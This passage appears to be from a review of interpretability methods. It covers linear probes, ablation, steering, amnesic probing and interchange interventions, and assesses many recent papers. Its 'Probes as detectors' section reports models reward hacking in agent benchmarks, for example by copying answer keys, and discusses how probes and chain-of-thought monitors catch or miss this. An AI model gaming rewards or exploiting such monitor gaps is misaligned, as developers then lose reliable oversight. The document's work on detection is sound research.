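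### Probes for reasoning

A probe meant to detect reasoning can pick up many other features of the text instead. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they treated as tests of deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B distinguished the three with 100% accuracy. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have recognised the benchmark rather than the reasoning.

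The team then removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format. The confound is real, but this test can't show that it explains all of the separation. Each kind of reasoning in their data had its own single benchmark, so removing what the benchmark's identity predicts also removes what the kind of reasoning predicts. A fair test would need several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning.

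*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3 models rank passages from Augustine's sermons by how closely they paralleled a given passage in form and meaning. Rankings were scored by mean average precision, which is 1 if every true parallel ranks above every false one. Probes scored 0.93, while the models scored 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly. This gap is weak evidence that the models knew more than they could say, because ranking the passages purely by their distance from the given one in the text scored 0.98, and adding the activations to that baseline improved it by only 0.0002. The prompted models had no information about distance because the researchers shuffled the candidates to remove it. On parallels between whole stories, which require more abstraction, probing lost its advantage, and both methods scored about 0.35.

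The truth of the conclusion is an especially troublesome nuisance variable when measuring logical validity. "All birds are fish, and all robins are birds, so all robins are fish" is valid, but its conclusion is false. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms, covering all 64 types with both true and false conclusions. Without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified every valid argument with a true conclusion in the test set, but only 61% of those with a false one. It correctly classified 98% of invalid arguments with a false conclusion and 68% of those with a true one.

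The researchers then computed a validity direction by taking the average activation when the model judged an argument valid and subtracting the average when it judged one invalid. They similarly computed a truth direction from its judgments of whether statements were true or false. In their two main models, the cosine similarity of these directions averaged between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The validity direction had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a direction for another relation between the same words. Some of the overlap between validity and truth may arise because "valid" and "true" are both ways of saying yes and the activations come from just before the answer. Either way, a probe along the validity direction would tend to give higher scores to arguments with true conclusions. Its accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid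 arguments with true conclusions is therefore much more informative than its overall accuracy.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested a probe on cases of this kind. They introduced flaws into the reasoning of correct solutions to maths problems, for example by shuffling or deleting steps, but kept the right final answer. Nine leading models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but Claude Fable 5, the best at spotting the flaws, caught only 83.4% of them. People with no special training solved 80.8% of a set of easier problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws in solutions to such problems.

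Sun and colleagues used open models, including GPT-oss-20B, and read the activation at the last token of the solution. They first trained a linear probe on cases the model had graded correctly, and at layer 18 it distinguished sound from flawed reasoning with about 89% accuracy. Its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly graded as sound. They conclude that a correct final answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's upcoming verdict, which always matches the soundness of the reasoning in correctly graded cases. A probe that predicted only the verdict would get nearly all the wrongly graded cases wrong.

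The team also trained an "oracle" probe on data that included the fooled cases. This probe could have learned to separate soundness from the verdict, but it stayed near chance on the fooled cases. This is better evidence that the information wasn't linearly available at that token. The model might still have represented a flaw where it occurred without carrying that information to the end of the solution.

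Games can show how much of the inference a probe could do alone. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) had three open models play games with hidden information, and trained linear probes to recover that information from the activation before each move. For four of the five hidden quantities, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. The paper also trained a linear predictor directly on the game information stated in the prompt. This predictor came close to the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting, but it stayed near chance on the opponent's type and on the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). A linear probe therefore couldn't have computed these two from the raw numbers, so the model's layers must have transformed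 the numbers usefully. As with the light, however, random nonlinear features might supply some of that transformation, and probing an untrained copy of the model would show how much.

### When the probe finds nothing

A low probe score can mean either that the model drew no inference or that the probe missed it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how much work it takes to tell these apart. Gemma-4-31B chose between two routes through a small abstract maze described in text, and Sion probed the activation just before the model's answer for a state on the route it didn't choose. The probe had to pick the state from six candidates in each of two versions of a maze. It got both right in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

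This is weak evidence that the model never considered the other route, because the same probe also failed to identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. The probe compared the activation with each candidate's name out of context, which gave it almost no usable information. When Sion replaced the names with activations from the places where the model had read them, the probe got about 69% of pairs right. This result is also hard to interpret. Each maze had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each route, so a probe that recognised the state on the chosen route could find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 81.8%.

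Sion then redesigned the mazes so that the unchosen route forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Swapping the two branches produced a matched pair of mazes. The candidates' own activations were identical across the pair, so only the activation before the answer could help the probe tell the branches apart. As a positive control, Sion also required the probe to identify a state on the chosen route from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. The first version scored 39.9%, so Sion treated its failure on the unchosen route as inconclusive. With more data and a better layer, the probe scored 88.6% on the control but still only 52.1% on the unchosen route, where guessing gives 50% (p = 0.18).

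This null result deserves more weight than the original one. The 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a strong signal for this probe at this position is unlikely, though a weak signal, or one somewhere else, is still possible. When the prompt gave the differing rules *before* the candidates' names, so that the activations at those names could reflect the rules, accuracy rose to 70.3%.

Researchers can also check a probe's sensitivity by planting a signal for it to find. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines whether activations during written reasoning reveal the model's final answer or only the answer it is about to mention. At layer 28 of Qwen3.5-4B, a probe recovered the next mention with 96.6% accuracy and the final answer with 20.4%. On the same task, the method could detect an artificial final-answer signal at a tenth of the planted strength, so it would probably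 have detected a real signal of that form. But the planted signal lay along the direction being tested, so the check can't show whether the model represents the answer in some other form.

Probe accuracy also varies with position. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), the accuracy of probes for the direction of movement in a grid task rose steadily with how strongly another readout, the Jacobian lens, responded to direction words at the same position. The lens scores words by an activation's average effect on the model outputting them, immediately or later. The relationship held even away from the positions where the model wrote those words.

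Sobotka and colleagues' one exception shows that the readout method matters. In a game where players give clues about a secret word, asking the model for the word worked better than reading its activations. The researchers attribute this to how they read the activations. They compared them with the model's stored vectors for the possible words instead of training a probe, and this comparison only works if the model represents its guess in much the same form as the word itself.

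*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents how a similar readout, the logit lens, can fail. The logit lens takes activations from earlier layers and compares them with the model's vocabulary, as the model normally does only at the end. The experiments tested steering vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task, on 12 tasks in each of six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, adding the vector made the model perform the task even though the logit lens couldn't read the answer from the intermediate layers.

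## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Some steering vectors worked where the logit lens could read nothing, so a model can use information that a readout misses. The opposite mismatch is a bigger problem for probes, because a probe can read a value almost perfectly from a direction that the model ignores. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention, which means changing an activation during a run and seeing what happens to the answer.

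### Deleting, adding and erasing

Ablation removes something from the activation. Suppose the "spider" probe has weights w at layer 20. Dividing w by its length gives a vector u of length 1, and the product u·h measures how far the activation h extends in that direction. The researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u

and lets the remaining layers run. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The probe now returns the same number for every prompt, while everything at right angles to u stays as it was. To remove a subspace of several dimensions, the researcher subtracts the activation's extent along each of several perpendicular directions.

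If the model stops answering "eight", some later layer probably depended on the activation's component along u. The deletion could also have damaged a feature whose direction overlaps with u, or produced an activation unlike those the later layers received in training. Researchers therefore repeat the deletion with random directions.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because backup copies or self-repair may have made up for the loss. A later layer may also write the same information back. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tests directions for empathy in counselling dialogues, guards against this by removing a direction from the output of every layer, at every token position, while the model writes. Even then, the readable directions gave at most partial control over the replies' empathy, which was scored automatically.

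Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

h′ = h + αu

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by adding αu to its activations, where u is a direction meant to represent the property and α sets the strength. They often get u by averaging the activations for prompts that have the property and subtracting the average for prompts that don't. If the model uses the property, a positive α should move its behaviour one way and a negative α the other.

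Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this pattern in an effect from behavioural economics: people tend to gamble more after a paper loss and less once the loss has been settled. Walsh and Barkett averaged the layer 18 activations of Gemma 3 4B over 756 matched pairs of prompts and subtracted the "paper" average from the "settled" one. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt on held-out data. They then added it at strengths from −50 to +150 while the model chose wagers of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs in 648 scenarios. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at both negative and positive strengths.

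The unchanged wagers suggest that the model can represent whether a loss is settled but doesn't use this when it bets. However, steering also had little effect on how the model labeled the scenarios. When it had to label each one as settled or on paper, it chose "settled" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at +100 and 12.0% at −100. This check used a slightly different version of the direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. If steering barely changes whether the model treats a loss as settled, the unchanged wagers are weak evidence about whether it uses that judgment when it bets.

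Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to erase a property from the activations altogether. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, and trains a new probe on what remains. The researcher repeats these steps until no linear probe can predict the property better than guessing. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher then runs the model on the edited activations and compares its behaviour with a run that removes the same number of random directions.

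*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original experiments as finding that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance to the task. It adds that an erasure has to be complete and selective. INLP can fail to be either. It stops linear probes from reading the property, but later layers are nonlinear and may still recover it. And if most spiders in the data come with webs, erasing "spider" will also erase much of "webs".

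### A probe for dates

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) uses questions such as "How many days are there between March 15th and June 22nd?" to compare the directions a probe reads with the directions the model needs.

The probe places each date on a circle, so that December 31st lies next to January 1st, and predicts the sine and cosine of its angle. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, it accounted for 98.1% of the variation (R² = 0.981). The model answered 42% of the duration questions correctly. Removing the probe's subspace lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing a random subspace would.

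The team then trained a second subspace at the same layer, optimizing for how removing it affected the answers. Deleting this subspace, which has four of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%. Deleting a random four-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 0.04 points across 25 such subspaces. The same procedure reduced accuracy from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B.

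The probe's subspace and the trained subspace were about 88° apart, averaged over matched pairs of directions. Identical subspaces are 0° apart, and perpendicular ones are 90° apart. Two random subspaces would also be about 88° apart. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe is no closer to the model's computation than a random direction would be.

They also traced how the model might get from dates to durations. Some attention heads respond most strongly to pairs of dates about one or two months (30 or 61 days) apart. Disabling the top ten together lowered performance by 17.2 points, mostly because of the heads in layers 11 and 12. The MLPs in layers 18 and 19 add mostly to the probe's subspace, while those from layer 20 onwards add more to the trained one. The team interprets this as a shift from representing dates to representing durations. On this interpretation, the probe decodes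 calendar dates correctly, but the model calculates durations from something else.

A probe on an untrained Pythia 1.4B reached an R² of 0.956. Most of a date's position in the year follows from its month, so a probe that only recognised the month and guessed its midpoint would have an R² of about 0.977. A network with random weights can keep the names of the months distinguishable, and a linear probe can learn a position for each. The probe's near-perfect score on Gemma is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred anything, let alone that it uses what the probe reads.

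### Why the readable direction and the used one can differ

The paper's explanation starts from what each method optimises. Let h be an activation, shifted so that its average is zero, and let z be the property the probe predicts. A least-squares probe has weights proportional to

Σ⁻¹c

Here c lists the covariance of each entry of h with z, and Σ is the covariance matrix of h. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to entries that carry z with little noise and less to entries that repeat each other. The formula contains nothing about the layers after the probe.

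The direction the model is most sensitive to depends on exactly those layers. Let f be the model's output, for example its score for the right answer, and let g be the gradient of f, which lists how fast f changes as each entry of h changes. A small push of size ε along u changes f by about ε(u·g). The average squared change over many prompts is

ε² uᵀGu

where G is the average of ggᵀ. The direction u that makes this largest is the leading eigenvector of G. It matches the probe's direction only if Σ⁻¹c happens to be that eigenvector. (For a deletion, the size of the push is the activation's own extent along u, so variance in the data matters too.)

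A case with two numbers shows how far apart the directions can be. Suppose z has variance 1 and the model stores two copies of it:

x1 = z + noise of variance 0.01

x2 = z + independent noise of variance 0.25

Suppose also that the later layers read only x2. The best probe weights each copy by one over its noise variance, so its weights are in the ratio 100 to 4. The angle between (100, 4) and the direction of x2 has a cosine of 4/√(100² + 4²), or about 0.04, so the angle is 87.7°. The probe has an R² of 0.99, but its direction is almost entirely along x1, which the later layers don't read.

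The activation (1, 1) gives the same pattern of results as the date study. Deleting the probe's direction leaves about (−0.04, 0.96), so the output falls only from 1 to 0.96. Deleting x2 instead reduces the output to 0, but the probe's estimate of z falls only from 0.99 to 0.95.

But the model does use z in this example. It gets z from the noisier copy, and a second round of amnesic probing would reveal this, because a new probe trained after the first deletion would still have an R² of about 0.79. Removing that probe's direction too would take the output to 0. A harmless deletion therefore shows only that the model can do without one direction, not that it doesn't use the property.

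Fadnavis and colleagues also tried broader erasure. INLP, limited to four dimensions, did not reduce the model's accuracy, and a one-step method called LEACE raised it by a point. These results make a second linear copy of the calendar information at the edited position less likely. But according to an appendix, they made the edit at the "pre-token position", apparently the last position before the answer. The dates are at earlier positions, and the heads that seem to matter most act ten layers later. If the appendix is right, the model could be using the calendar information at the dates' own tokens rather than where the team deleted it.

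The covariance argument shows that the two directions can differ, but not that they will typically be as far apart as 88°. There is some reason to expect training to bring them closer together, since the later layers learn to read from places where the information is available.

### What did the damaging subspace contain?

An angle of 88° is expected by chance in a space this large, so it reveals little about what the subspaces do. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the typical angle is about arccos √(k/d), or 88.3° for two dimensions out of 2,304 and 87.6° for four. A subspace can be this close to orthogonal to the trained one and still matter a great deal. In the same study, the four directions along which the activations vary most lie 86.7° from the trained subspace, within a degree of the random value, but removing them lowers performance by 18.5 points.

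The paper is also inconsistent about how the team found the damaging subspace. They call the method Distributed Alignment Search, which in its standard form trains on swaps between runs instead of deletions. The main text and pseudocode describe minimising the model's loss on the right answer while the subspace is missing. Taken literally, this would find directions that the model does better without. But according to the table of notation, the training maximises the loss. The final losses in the appendix are also negative, at around −105 for four dimensions, and a loss of the form −log p can't be negative unless someone has flipped its sign. Since accuracy fell to zero, the search almost certainly maximised the loss.

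That matters because a search for damage may find a way to break the model that has little to do with how it normally works. Removing all four dimensions raised the loss by about 69 nats (units of natural logarithm), cutting the probability of the right answer to about 10⁻³⁰ of its former value. If the model had only lost the dates and guessed evenly among 365 possible durations, its loss would be about 5.9. In one evaluation, no answer began with a readable whole number after the deletion. At layer 1, the features most aligned with the subspace respond to forms of "to be", such as the "is" just before the answer. The deletion may partly destroy the model's ability to predict what kind of answer comes next.

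The random controls partly address this objection. They show that removing four arbitrary dimensions does no harm, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the trained subspace held about 19% of the activation's length, while a random one held 4% and the probe's held 3%. The amount of length removed can't explain the result by itself, though, because removing the directions of 50 sparse-autoencoder features took away 58% of the length and lowered the score by only 11.5 points.

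A better reply is that the deletion's effect was mostly specific to calendar problems. The team made the same deletion on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars. The model still got every addition and counting problem right, so it had not lost the general ability to answer with a number. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on problems about removing items from a set, which might use some of the same subtraction as duration problems. Training from five different starting points also led to similar four-dimensional subspaces, so the search wasn't finding a new weak spot each time.

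However, removing the subspace lowered accuracy by 9 points on duration questions built from different templates (from 17.5% to 8.5%), compared with 36 points on the original questions. Some of what the search found must therefore be specific to the original wording. The model also got 58% of the original questions wrong before the intervention, and an unreliable skill may be easier to disrupt than a reliable one. A test on single-digit addition partly addresses this concern, though it had only 25 prompts. Removing a trained subspace lowered accuracy from 100% to 32%, while removing the probe's subspace did not lower it.

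The study gives good evidence that a nearly perfect probe can identify a subspace the model doesn't need. Its evidence that the other subspace holds the duration calculation is weaker, because deleting a subspace can make the model fail through general damage. A stronger test would replace the subspace's contents with those from another pair of dates. If the model then gave the number of days between the substituted dates, general damage would be a much less likely explanation.

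### Partial use, and use somewhere else

The date study may be an extreme case. Tiwari and colleagues started from a direction for truth that does affect behaviour, and asked which of its components produce that effect. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, along with an instruction to respond deceptively, and examined the activations at layer 20 just before the model answered "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

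The probe's and the model's feature rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features. They shared 22 of their top 200, far more than the 2.44 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top features were still missing from the model's list. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's reading. When the team chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with the shared features flipping 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

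Some of this gap comes from how the team chose the features. The shared features had to score well on sensitivity, so they should flip more answers. The alignment score ignores how active a feature is, and a feature that never fires affects neither the probe's reading nor the answer. Features chosen with activity taken into account flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the most closely aligned features. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, but a better one when combined with data on which features are active.

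The answers also changed mostly in one direction. When the shared features were removed in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", and removing them did not make it more honest.

The probe's direction has a larger effect in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. Linear probes predicted instruction-tuned models' final answers just before the models began their written reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering along the probes' directions flipped the answers in more than half of cases. So the directions a probe can read and the directions a model uses can overlap enough to be useful, but researchers have to test this in each case.

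Fine-tuning can change whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) studied moral framing, such as describing an action sympathetically. A linear probe could read the framing in a model that had only been pretrained, but the framing had no causal effect on that model's moral judgment. In the instruction-tuned version, the framing did affect the judgment. The paper attributes this to tuning changing how later layers read the representation. That fits the covariance argument, because the probe's success doesn't depend on what those layers do, so it can do equally well in both models.

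A comparison across models supports the same conclusion less directly. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) probed 32 open models for syntactic structure and found that the results did not predict how the models did on targeted tests of English syntax. Probe scores are therefore not a reliable way to rank models' grammatical ability. The finding doesn't show that any one model fails to use the syntax it represents, because models can differ on such tests for many other reasons.

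Often the model does use the property, but in a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a property that a model has to infer gradually, the expertise of its conversation partner. The dialogues were about research plans, and the partners had four levels of expertise. Probes read the level best in the early layers, and their accuracy fell to near chance before the middle of the network. The researchers then inserted the difference between levels at various depths and measured the effect on a fixed readout in a late layer. The difference had almost no effect when inserted where probes worked best. When inserted past the midpoint, it reached the readout almost completely, and the effect was more than ten times as large.

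This result makes it hard to choose where to put a probe, because the probe does best at layers where the information isn't yet active and finds almost nothing where it is. Some of the contrast might arise because a change made at a late layer passes through fewer layers before it reaches a late readout. The experiment included a random control matched for content, and a second method that didn't rely on probes located the transition at the same layer. However, the experiment covered only one model and a set of synthetic dialogues, and it measured an internal readout rather than the text the model goes on to write.

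*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that early layers used the size of a quantity when making comparisons. Late layers kept the sizes in an orderly arrangement, but changing them there had no effect on the comparison. The intervention tested only one linear direction, so late layers might use size in some other form. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotions in three models that handle speech and images as well as text, and found that the best layers for reading and for steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, reading worked best at the last layer, where steering has no later layers to act through.

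Probe accuracy may not even narrow down which layers matter causally. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, scored 100% at all 32 layers, although the intervention's effect was concentrated at layer 5. A weaker probe, limited to the single direction used in the intervention, scored higher in the first half of the network than in the second, but it didn't identify layer 5 either.

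### Probes as detectors

Static probes can still be useful, because many of their users don't need to know what the model uses. People can use a barometer to predict a storm even though it doesn't cause the storm. They can likewise use a probe to flag misconduct if its reading correlates with misconduct reliably enough, even if no later layer uses the direction the probe reads.

One example is reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut, such as copying an answer key, instead of doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The internet passages that activated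 this direction most strongly included one about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and one about a program that cheated by hiding information in images. The resulting probes caught hacks that monitors of the written chain of thought had missed, and worked on data well beyond their training examples.

The title's "know" is stronger than it needs to be for this purpose. The passages suggest that the direction tracks something like gaming a measure, and not just a habit of the synthetic code. A developer can pause a suspicious run without first settling whether that signal leads the model to cheat. But the developer does need the rate of false alarms, because when at least half of all runs contain a hack, a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time.

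A detector also has to add information that simpler signals don't provide. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studied probes that predict a model's loss on each token, which measures how wrong its prediction of that token is. The model's confidence, the probability it gives its most likely token, also helps predict loss and requires no probe. In GPT-2, the correlation between probe and loss was 0.514, but it fell to 0.289 after controlling for confidence and the length of the activation. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal (range 43.8% to 75.8%). This figure need not hold for probes of deception or reward hacking, but simpler signals could also account for some of what those probes detect.

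A modest but real effect remained. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence monitor missed, with 20% of cases flagged. It isn't clear how useful this is, because that depends on how the flags are divided between the two monitors. If the probe made all of them, flagging the same number of cases at random would catch about one in five of those errors.

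Fadnavis and colleagues argue that a detector can't safely ignore whether the model uses what the probe reads. They edited activations so that the contents of their damaging subspace moved by 71 days while the probe's reading stayed within 5.7 days of the true date. The probe can therefore miss a change in that subspace. But they measured the 71-day change there, not in the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that it would alter the model's behaviour.

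The two-copy example gives a simpler version of the worry. Training could scramble x1, the copy that the model ignores, and the probe reading x1 would fail without any change in the model's outputs to reveal it. If the probe read x2, scrambling that copy would at least make the model's answers worse.

Carmichael found a real signal that disappeared during training. Among Pythia models, which share a training recipe, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with a confidence-controlled correlation of about 0.10, roughly what an uninformative probe can score. Six other designs ended between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael followed one model of each kind through training. Both had the signal at the earliest checkpoint measured, and one lost it while its text predictions kept improving. A developer who relies on such a probe would have to retest it after every round of training.

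## How can a whole chain of reasoning be tested?

Deleting a direction tests only the prediction that the answer will get worse, which general damage could also cause, as in the date study. An intervention is much more informative if researchers can predict which new answer it will produce.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it works in two steps, first s = a + b and then s + c. The researcher runs it on 2, 3 and 4 (the base), and it answers 9. The researcher also runs it on 5, 1 and 8 (the source) and saves the activation from the place where s should be. The researcher then reruns the base, replacing the activation at that place with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now add 6, the source's intermediate sum, to 4, the base's third number, and answer 10. A network that was merely disrupted by the replacement would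 be unlikely to answer 10, and one that copied the source's answer would give 14.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turns such swaps into a general method. The researcher writes down an algorithm as a set of variables and chooses an alignment, which maps each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then makes the same swap, called an interchange intervention, in the algorithm and in the network, and compares the answers. If the answers agree for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the network's detail but responds to changes in the same way.

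A real network rarely matches the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If 870 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted answer, the IIA is 0.87. With only two possible answers, a worthless alignment can score about 0.5.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a logic task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "no angry baker eats no bread" contradicts "every baker eats no bread". The labels came from an algorithm that compares matching words, then the phrases they form, then the whole sentences. BERT, a transformer, got 88% of a hard test set right, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed the algorithm's phrase-by-phrase structure,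 while the LSTM showed no sign of it.

### What a swap can tell apart

The algorithms (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give the same answer for any three numbers, so nobody can tell which one a network uses from its ordinary answers. A swap can separate them because their intermediates differ. With the base 2, 3, 4 and the source 5, 1, 8, the answer after the swap depends on what the overwritten place holds:

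| What the place holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 9 |
| a + b | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| b + c | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| a | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| c | 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 14 |
| a + c | 13 + 3 = 16 |

The source is useful only if the two orders of addition predict different results. If its third number were 7, both would predict 10. Overwriting a whole layer at every token is also uninformative, because the network then just processes the source from that layer on and gives 14 whichever order it uses.

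This method can't by itself show that the network has already added a and b. If the place holds 2 and 3 separately, overwriting them with 5 and 1 still leads to 10. The swap therefore shows only that the later layers get a and b, or their sum, from that place. Likewise, swapping both of Ann and Bob's coin tosses changes the light as predicted, even if no layer has yet worked out whether it is on. Researchers can check whether the values are still separate by swapping smaller parts of the place. If swapping one part gives 12, the network still holds a on its own there.

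Redundancy can cause the opposite error. If the network keeps two copies of a + b and uses their average, swapping one copy gives 9.5. The prediction fails even though the researcher identified the steps correctly and missed only the second copy.

The spider sentence needs a slightly different test, because the model may merely associate "spider" with "eight". The base can be a question about the number of *wings* on the animal that spins webs (zero), and the source a question about the number of *legs* on the insect that makes honey (six). If the researcher replaces only the animal in the base with the one from the source, the model should answer "four", because bees have four wings. A model that merely associated "bee" with "six" would fail. This tests composition as well as use, because the second step has to look up the requested property of whichever animal the first step supplies.

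Testing a longer chain requires nested swaps. For example, an algorithm might compute s = a + b, then t = s + c, then t + d. Swapping s and t in separate experiments can give the right answer each time even if s reaches the output by a route that bypasses t. The general theory by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) avoids this problem with nested swaps, which an earlier version, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), defines as a recursive interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is 2, 3, 4, 1 and the source input is 5, 1, 8, 2. During the run on the source, the researcher replaces s with 2 from a third input, so t should become 2 + 8 = 10. The researcher then moves this new t into the run on the base, where the answer should be 10 + 1 = 11. If the network had computed t without using s, t would still be 14 and the answer would be 15.

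Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that should not change the model's output if the hypothesis is right. If a place holds only a + b, replacing its activation for 2 and 3 with its activation for 1 and 4 should leave the answer at 9. The procedure makes such replacements throughout the hypothesised chain. It also fills every part of the model that should be irrelevant with activations from random inputs. Without that second step, a hypothesis about a place that has no effect on the output would pass. Researchers then measure how much the model's performance drops. A large drop means that the hypothesis left out something the performance depends on.

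### Variables spread over many neurons

A swap has to target the right place, and that place may not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. A network receives two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

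h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The model answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Suppose the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the answer to "true". If a researcher assumes that h1 holds p and overwrites it with the source's value of 0.60, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false".

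It was a mistake to look for p in one neuron, because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q, as if someone had plotted the two inputs on a graph and rotated it by 20 degrees. Reversing the rotation puts p and q on separate axes. If the researcher swaps p there and then reapplies the rotation, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns the rotation instead of requiring the researcher to know it. For a variable that occupies k dimensions, the swap is

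h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

where R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by R reads off an activation's position along those directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns the difference between the two positions back into a change to the activation. Everything at right angles to the k directions stays as it was in the base. DAS starts with random directions, makes many swaps, and adjusts R to raise the probability of the answers that the algorithm predicts. The network's own weights don't change.

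The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token positions and k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version of the method, Boundless DAS, to study the language model Alpaca. Boundless DAS also learns how many dimensions to swap, using a mask with values between 0 and 1.

DAS works very well for entangled computation in which a variable can be spread across all the neurons in a layer and each neuron can help carry several variables. It is less suited to superposition, because it assigns different variables perpendicular directions instead of overlapping ones. If information exists only in a combination, as with the light, DAS may find the inputs to that combination instead of the result.

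Geiger and colleagues tested for that last problem. They trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two decisions. DAS aligned this algorithm with the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer at an IIA of 1.00, while the best alignment with blocks of neurons reached 0.60. A rival algorithm, which copies the first object and does all the comparing in the final step, also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA was about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

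They then checked whether a smaller subspace within the one for "the first pair matches" held the identity of the first object. The IIA was again about 0.5, so the network apparently held the result of the comparison and not just the objects. This is the kind of evidence needed to show an unwritten inference. However, it comes from a small network trained on a single task, and the scores are the best of three runs on the training data.

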